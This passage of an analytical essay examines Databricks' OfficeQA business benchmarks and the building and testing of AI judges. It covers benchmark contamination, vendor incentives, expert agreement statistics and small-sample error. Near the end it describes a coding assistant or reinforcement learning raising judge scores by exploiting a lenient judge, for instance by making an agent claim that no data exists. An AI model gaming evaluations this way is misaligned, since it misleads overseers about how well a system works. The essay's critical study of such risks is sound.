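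OfficeQA Pro followed in March 2026. It consists of the 133 questions that at least one of those two models had failed in an agent set-up with parsed documents. Newer models got the following scores:

| Model | All PDFs | All documents, parsed | Only the relevant pages, parsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 54.1% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 56.4% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18.1% | 29.3% | 46.6% |

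Again, Claude led GPT-5.4 on one version of the documents and trailed it on the parsed version, though by only three questions.

People scored lower than the agents on a sample of the benchmark. Three annotators who had helped write it tried 30 of the original 246 questions, none of them their own. With all the PDFs, they averaged 34.6% and took 31 minutes per question, while the three agents averaged 50.0% and took 15 minutes. Some of the human mistakes were minor, such as answering "19.519 trillion" when the question asked for millions. The sample is small and the annotators were not Treasury analysts, but their results suggest that the scoring rule is stricter than many offices would be.

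Scores have since risen further. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* reported 50% for GPT-5.5. Bozhinov, in *SOTA results on Databricks OfficeQA*, gives 57.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 58.65% for a system from Parsewise, a company that sells document analysis. Parsewise's system, which used two of Google's smaller Gemini models, answered 78 questions correctly, one more than Fable 5.

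### A second archive

Higher scores could mean that agents had become better at grounded reasoning, or only at working with Treasury Bulletins, so Databricks needed documents that developers had not tuned their agents on. Its *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2*, published on 6 August 2026, describes a benchmark with 90 questions about another archive, the federal government's accounts of receipts and expenditures. The archive contains about 1,400 PDFs and 120,000 pages from 1793 to 2024, which the Treasury had never released as a single dataset.

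One of the easier questions is what John Jay earned as Chief Justice in the second half of 1793. To answer it, an agent must understand that "do." in the old ledger stands for "ditto". Others take much more searching. Answering a V2 question requires 6.7 documents on average, compared with about two for OfficeQA Pro.

AI agents drafted the new questions. Software picked a period, a topic, a method of analysis and a number of documents, and one agent then searched the archive and wrote a question to match. Other agents tried to solve it from scratch, and another checked their solutions. People reviewed the remaining questions and kept only those with a clear, correct answer. This is much cheaper than writing questions by hand, but a question that no agent can solve may fail the automatic checks, so the method could leave out the hardest tasks.

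Databricks first used the questions in a competition for 11 academic teams. Their agents averaged 41.1%, and the winner got 63.3%. Four leading models running in their makers' agent software averaged 37.5%. The same four averaged 52.8% in Genie, Databricks' agent for company data. Genie also uses Databricks' parser, so the gain is not due to the agent alone. The 24-point gain that Databricks advertises comes from a different set of five models, which averaged 26.0% without Genie. Genie's best score was 60%, three questions behind the winning team. Parsewise later announced a new best result on V2 for Navi, its research agent.

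These scores do not show whether earlier progress carried over to new documents, because V2 is also harder in several ways. A model might do worse on it even if its skills carried over perfectly. A cleaner test would have used new documents with questions of the same difficulty.

### Old troubles in a business benchmark

OfficeQA has the usual problems of a published test. Its questions and answers were at first freely available on GitHub, where an agent with web access could have looked them up. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledged this risk, though none of the models referred to the file in their tests with web search. In May 2026 Databricks moved the questions to Hugging Face and began requiring users to request access. The purpose was to keep browsing agents out, according to *OfficeQA*, Databricks' guide to the benchmark's files. The restriction came about five months after release,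 so it doesn't affect copies that people had already made.

The documents are also a problem because models can learn Treasury statistics from the web, which they can't do with a company's private files. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that newer models could answer some of the questions from memory, although earlier models could not.

Bozhinov disputes 15 of the 133 recorded answers, mostly because later bulletins revised the figures. If Parsewise's answers are right, its score rises from 58.65% to 69.9%. The company benefits from these corrections, and Databricks had not confirmed them when Bozhinov wrote. But OfficeQA Pro may well have a higher error rate than the original set, because a question with a wrong recorded answer counts as hard when even agents that solve it correctly are marked wrong. If 15 of the original 246 questions had wrong answers, the error rate would be 6%. If all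 15 were among the 133 hard questions, the error rate in that subset would be 11%.

Developers can also tune their agents to a business benchmark as easily as to an academic one. Erich Elsen, a research scientist at Databricks, told VentureBeat that the company meant OfficeQA mainly for evaluation, and that agents tuned too closely to it might not do well elsewhere. Databricks now recommends V2 as the test set for agents developed on OfficeQA Pro. V2 is also public, and it will work as a test set only as long as developers don't tune their agents on it too.

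### A stand-in made by a seller

heise online's *Confronting Reality* questioned how well a single collection can represent the variety of documents inside companies. The Treasury's archive is a good stand-in for decades of financial reports. It is a poor one for a law firm's contracts or a manufacturer's complaint emails, where the answer is often a judgement and not a number.

Databricks also has a commercial interest in the results, because its benchmark depends heavily on parsing and it sells a parser. In its own comparison, three models averaged 50.4% on OfficeQA Pro with its parser, 38.4% with Docling, a free alternative, and 31.1% with a product from unstructured.io. Outsiders can check such claims because Databricks has released the data and the scoring code. The selection of questions may have worked against its parser, since OfficeQA Pro leaves out every question that both original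 agents solved using the parser's output. Still, Databricks chose a task in which its product helps a great deal. A company whose files are already clean digital text should expect a smaller gain.

Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*, criticises a rival, OpenAI, for the opposite choice. In September 2026 OpenAI launched an agent that answers questions about company data but published no benchmark for it. Kerner thinks buyers should take that into account, which seems fair, although a seller's own benchmark is hardly neutral evidence.

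### Do general and business scores rise together?

There is decent evidence against the strong version of Frankle's claim. Desai and colleagues had already found that tests of different abilities often rank models similarly. Databricks' own results largely follow this pattern, and a buyer who picked a model by its general reputation would have done well. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues ran 11 models in the same agent on OfficeQA Pro, and within each company's range the larger models generally did better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.1%, Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.9%, and the small Haiku 4.5 scored 33.8%. GPT-5.4 scored 51.1% and GPT-5 Mini scored 30.8%.

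The ranking was less stable near the top. The tables in that experiment were in HTML, the format of web pages. When the researchers switched to Markdown, a simpler text format, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 46.6% to 55.6%. That moved it from fourth place to a tie for first with its successor, Opus 4.6.

Public benchmarks have also moved closer to real jobs, so "general" and "business" tests differ less than they did in 2023. OpenAI's GDPval tests models on producing reports, spreadsheets and other work from a range of occupations. Mazeika and colleagues' Remote Labor Index (2025) tests agents on real freelance projects and compares the results with a professional's. Databricks objected that most of GDPval's tasks are irrelevant to its customers, citing one in which a music producer has to make an instrumental track. It also pointed out that GDPval supplies the documents each task needs,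 so the agent never has to search a large archive.

Strong general models tend to lead these tests too. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 came first on a general index and on two tests of knowledge work, one of them a version of GDPval. This evidence is partly circular because the index includes those two tests. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) provides more independent evidence. Google DeepMind created its 200 private tasks, which come from ten industries and require agents to work from material such as building plans and medical scans. An AI judge scores each result against about 70 criteria. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest general models, led with 57% on the harder criteria, ahead of Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon with 54%.

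So general scores are useful for drawing up a shortlist of models but poor for choosing among them. They also leave out the software around the model, which can matter more than the choice of model. On V2, moving Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic's agent software to Genie raised its accuracy by 14 points and cut the cost per question to about a ninth.

In the Madrona interview, Frankle said that searching a company's documents and giving the results to a model works very well in some cases and fails completely in others. He found it hard to predict which, and said customers should "try it and find out". His employer has done this with coding agents. Databricks (2026) compared them on its own codebase of several million lines to help it balance engineering cost against performance, and published the results in July 2026.

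## Defining what a customer wants and building judges to measure it

A company that tries AI on its own work has to be able to recognise a good result, and Frankle thinks many cannot. In an April 2026 interview with ACM SIGAI, the Association for Computing Machinery's artificial intelligence group, he argued that measurement limits the use of AI more than intelligence does. He said models can already solve more problems than people use them for, but organisations often cannot say what success would look like.

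Frankle has long argued for the first premise. In a podcast interview with UX Magazine, he said that with language models engineers had built nuclear fusion but forgotten the power lines. He thought people would keep finding new uses for existing models even if progress stopped for five or ten years. That is plausible, but it doesn't mean that intelligence has stopped mattering. OfficeQA Pro is an awkward case for his view because success on it is clearly defined, yet the best scores are still below 60%.

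Databricks' *MemAlign*, which introduces a method for tuning AI judges, gives an example that supports the second premise. A user asks for revenue by customer segment in the last quarter of 2024, and an AI system writes a database query. An AI judge approves the query as correct and efficient, but a company expert rejects it because it reads raw tables instead of the company's certified version of the data, counts cancelled orders and does not convert currencies. The user's request mentions none of these requirements, so the judge has no way to know them.

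Frankle's conclusion goes further than his premises support. A capable model may also go unused because it costs too much, the company's lawyers object, or nobody has connected it to the company's systems. On the podcast he named two unsolved problems, describing what one wants and then building a system that does it, and only the first is about measurement. Showing that measurement is the bigger obstacle would require comparing similar companies with and without good measures.

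### Programs and AI systems

Frankle compares the work to programming. A programmer specifies what a program should do, builds it, verifies that it works, and revises the tests when they turn out to have missed something. The comparison does not hold for verification. Anyone who can read code can see roughly what a well-written program does, bugs aside, but an AI system's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and reading them would not tell anyone how it will answer a customer. Testing therefore matters more for AI than for ordinary software, but Frankle told UX Magazine that AI still lacked software's established testing methods.

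In *coSTAR*, a March 2026 account of how Databricks develops its agents, Frankle's colleague Alkis Polyzotis treats an agent's prompts and tools as the source code and a set of AI judges as the test suite. People can read the prompts and tools, but the same agent can respond differently to the same request on two runs, so a test has to check properties of the result rather than require one exact output. A run can take tens of minutes, and a mistake at step 3 may not cause a visible failure until step 7.

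Running the agent is slow, so Databricks records every run. Engineers can then change a judge and rescore the recordings in seconds, without running the agent again. A recording can be thousands of lines long, so the judges use search tools to find the relevant part. Polyzotis reports that automated testing cut the time to verify a change from two weeks to hours.

### Is building a benchmark a cop-out?

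On the same podcast, Frankle called telling people to build a benchmark a "total cop out". He had long told companies to find a way to measure what they want before paying to train a model, and he still held that view. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that everyone working with AI must figure out how to measure success.

(He probably said both things in the summer of 2025. UX Magazine's *Nuclear Fusion, No Power Lines* says that the recording dates from "last summer" and that the magazine released it ahead of Databricks' annual summit. A companion essay puts his 2023 appearance three years earlier, which makes it the 2026 summit.)

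The two remarks are consistent because a benchmark is different from a specification, which states what an AI system should do precisely enough to check against. Whoever writes a benchmark's scoring rule must already know what counts as a good answer. In the revenue example, a company could collect 500 requests with a plausible query for each and end up rewarding queries that count cancelled orders. Frankle complained that the advice to build a benchmark skips the harder step of deciding what a good answer is.

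Frankle did not claim to know what a good specification looks like. It might be a few sentences, a record of thumbs up and thumbs down, or a collection of prompts with no answers. He also thought none of the automated tools for building benchmarks, including his own attempts, worked very well. In June of that year his employer had launched Agent Bricks. According to SiliconANGLE's *How Databricks’ Agent Bricks uses AI to judge AI* (2025), it creates an agent for a requested task and then generates AI judges to assess it.

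People rarely finish a specification before they start testing. Polyzotis points out that experts find it laborious to write down everything that makes a piece of work good, but can easily judge whether an example is good or bad. The expert who rejects the revenue query may not think of the rule about cancelled orders until they see the query. Scoring examples is therefore a way to discover the specification, and building a test set is a cop-out only if nobody asks the experts for their reasons.

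### Judge Builder

Databricks released Judge Builder in 2025. According to its documentation, *Judge Builder* (2025), a developer first creates a judge by giving it a name and an instruction, then invites experts and picks recorded outputs for them to label. The software tunes the judge towards the experts' labels, and the developer compares the judge's performance before and after tuning. The first version handled only pass or fail verdicts.

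Experts label the outputs in small batches so that the team can check early whether the experts agree. VentureBeat reported that one customer's three experts gave the same output a 1, a 5 and a neutral rating. Averaging these ratings would have hidden the disagreement behind a middling score, and a judge tuned on them would have had no consistent target. Experts often disagree because a word is vague. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* describes two designers rating whether a design is "playful". One takes the word to mean creative language and the other bright colours.

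The remedy is to split a vague criterion into several precise ones, each with its own judge. In another of Databricks' examples, a customer complains about being charged twice. A support bot explains why and says one charge will be reversed within five to seven business days. The AI judge approved the reply, but an expert found it correct but too cold and wanted it to begin with some reassurance. A billing specialist might pass this reply and a support manager might fail it if the company asks them only whether it is good. When asked about accuracy and tone separately, they may well agree on both. The developer then learns that only the tone needs work, though somebody still has to decide how much tone matters.

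Databricks offers several methods for tuning a judge. One of them, MemAlign, gives the judge better instructions without changing the underlying model. When an expert explains a verdict, the software turns the explanation into a general rule, such as preferring certified data to raw tables, and also saves the case. To score a new output, the judge receives all the rules and the most similar saved cases. In tests with up to 50 examples, tuning with MemAlign took about 40 seconds and cost three cents, while the other methods in the comparison took between 9 and 85 minutes and cost $1 to $5.

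Databricks has said that 20 to 30 examples are enough to build a judge, but its documentation page *Align judges with humans* sets a minimum of 10 and recommends 50 to 100, of which at least 30% should be poor outputs. MemAlign brought visible improvements with as few as two to ten examples, so 20 or 30 may well be enough to improve a judge, though not to measure how good it is.

### What an agreement score means

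Teams that used this process reached inter-rater reliability scores of up to 0.6, compared with a typical 0.3, according to VentureBeat. Such scores usually correct for chance, because two experts who judge at random will still agree some of the time.

Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two raters, makes the correction like this. Suppose two experts assess 100 answers:

| | Expert B accepts | Expert B rejects |
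|---|---|---|
| **Expert A accepts** | 50 | 10 |
| **Expert A rejects** | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 80 answers. Each expert accepts 60% and rejects 40%, so if their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept 36% of the answers (0.6 × 0.6) and both reject 16% (0.4 × 0.4), and would agree on 52% by luck. Kappa is the agreement beyond luck divided by the most there could be:

(0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

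The result depends heavily on the mix of answers. If the experts both accepted 75 answers, both rejected 5 and disagreed on the other 20, with each accepting 10 of them, they would still agree on 80. But chance agreement would be 74.5%, and kappa would be only 0.22. A team could therefore raise its kappa from roughly Databricks' lower figure to its higher one by choosing a more even mix of good and bad outputs, even if its experts agreed no more often.

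It isn't clear that Databricks used kappa. Databricks' *LLM-based scorers* lists Cohen's kappa among the measures the company tracks for its AI judges, but does not connect it with the 0.6 and 0.3. The ordinary version compares two raters, and at least one customer had three. It also gives a disagreement between a 4 and a 5 the same weight as one between a 1 and a 5. Arize's *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment* mentions two alternatives, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Both can handle more than two raters, and alpha can also give near misses less weight. The 0.6 is good news only if Databricks calculated both figures the same way, on similar outputs.

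Experts also sometimes disagree for good reasons. Albrecht told Latent Space in June 2024 that two engineers could debate for a while whether a program has a good architecture, and that tests become harder to score as they become more realistic. Arize recommends keeping ties and close calls in the data rather than forcing a single label on them. A team that presses its experts to agree may raise its reliability score just by making them defer to the most senior person.

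Hamel Husain, whose advice Willison (2024) summarises, avoids the problem by using only one expert, who decides whether the AI achieved the desired outcome, yes or no, and writes an explanation for each verdict. This makes the verdicts more consistent and is probably enough for a small firm where one person has the final say. But if a bank's lawyers and sales staff want different things from a chatbot, relying on one expert would hide a conflict that the bank needs to settle.

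### Testing the judges

An AI judge can be wrong, so the team has to test it too. Databricks does this by measuring how far the judge's scores are from those of experts. *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, by Nosov, Martinović and colleagues, describes such a test. Databricks had built nine AI judges, each to score a different aspect of data-science notebooks written by one of its agents. Human experts then scored 50 notebooks by the same written rules, from 1 for bad to 3 for good.

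On average, four of the judges were within 0.10 points of the experts, but the one that scored how well the agent had trained its models was off by 0.68. If each of its errors was one point, it gave the wrong score to about two-thirds of the notebooks. The researchers also found that the judges scored too generously, so a team that relied on them would have overestimated its agent.

The researchers then tuned the judges with MemAlign, testing each notebook only with a judge that had not learned from it. The average error on model training fell to 0.18, and the average error on handling missing data fell from 0.474 to 0.053. Not every notebook had missing data, and the two averages for missing data would result if the total error across 19 notebooks fell from nine points to one. The 89% improvement that Databricks advertises may therefore come from very few cases. Only three of the nine judges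 showed a statistically significant improvement. The judge of data exploration got slightly worse, though this could be chance, and the human experts disagreed with one another most about data exploration.

Small samples make such tests imprecise. Suppose a judge agrees with an expert on 80% of 25 new examples. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) ≈ 0.16

so the true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 96%. With 100 examples, the margin is still 8 points. The examples also have to be new to the judge. In Databricks' experiments, tuned judges often got above 90% on examples they had learned from, which is no guide to how they will score unfamiliar ones.

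Using several judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a study from Apple, tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another. Each item had verdicts from 100 people. Because the models tended to make the same mistakes, the nine together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. If nine independent judges were each right 80% of the time, their majority would be right 98% of the time. Two such judges, with a coin toss to settle ties, would be right 80% of the time, no better than one. Business criteria may produce a different pattern of errors, but a company can't assume that judges from different makers will catch one another's mistakes.

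A judge that agrees with experts on average can also make a consistent error. An early study found that AI judges agreed with experts about 80% of the time. Adaline (2026), a company blog, accepts that figure but warns that the failures are not spread evenly and that teams should examine their own system's borderline outputs. DataRobot's *Judging judges* describes a judge that gave full credit when a system offered a plausible explanation for finding no data. This flaw alone distorted results by 10–20%, enough to make a mediocre system look excellent. DataRobot, like Databricks, sells AI tools to companies and has a reason to point out such problems, but the flaw is easy to believe.

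The fault would be more serious if a team also used that judge to improve the system. At Databricks, a coding assistant rewrites an agent until the judges pass it. With DataRobot's faulty judge, such an assistant might raise the score most easily by making the agent claim more often that there is no data. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn higher scores, carries the same risk. Polyzotis acknowledges that the coding assistant can produce an agent that does very well on the tests but fails on new requests. Databricks turns failures in real use into new tests, and an engineer reviews the assistant's changes. These safeguards work only for failures that somebody notices, because the judges cannot detect kinds of mistakes that none of them checks for.

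Even a judge that perfectly matched the experts would repeat their mistakes. The revenue query selects orders created between 1 October and 31 December 2024. If the database records the time of each order as well as the date, many systems will treat the second date as midnight at the start of 31 December and leave out nearly all of that day's sales. The expert in Databricks' example listed three faults but not this one. Tuning a judge on that expert's verdict would not teach it to catch the error, but a program that compared the total with the company's accounts would catch it. Databricks does use ordinary code for what code can check, such as whether a table has the right columns. Code can't check the tone of an apology in this way, and agreement among people who know the customers may be the best standard available.

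### Counting customers who come back

Frankle has named three signs that Judge Builder succeeds: customers use it again, spend more on AI, and go on to more advanced methods. All three measure adoption. In the ACM SIGAI interview, he said with unease that younger researchers treat adoption as the measure of their work.

Frankle himself cares about practical effects. He told UX Magazine that, even after the lottery ticket paper had made him well known, he considered an earlier report on police use of facial recognition his most important work because it had changed laws. But a product can spread without doing much good. At Databricks' 2026 summit, he compared trying to use the most AI to trying to write the most lines of code, which doesn't measure a program's quality (Databricks, 2026). The same objection applies to treating a customer's spending as a measure of success. A customer might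 spend more because its judges correctly showed that a system was useful, or because overly lenient judges made a poor one look good.

Repeat use is better evidence, since customers have some reason to drop a tool that wastes their experts' time. A business result would be better still. Databricks' *Evaluation-First AI Agents* reports that Zepto, an Indian delivery company whose AI agents handle over 100,000 support tickets a day, cut support costs by 65% with a system built around evaluation. But Zepto might have saved much of that money with the same agents and cruder tests, and lower costs don't show whether its customers got better answers.
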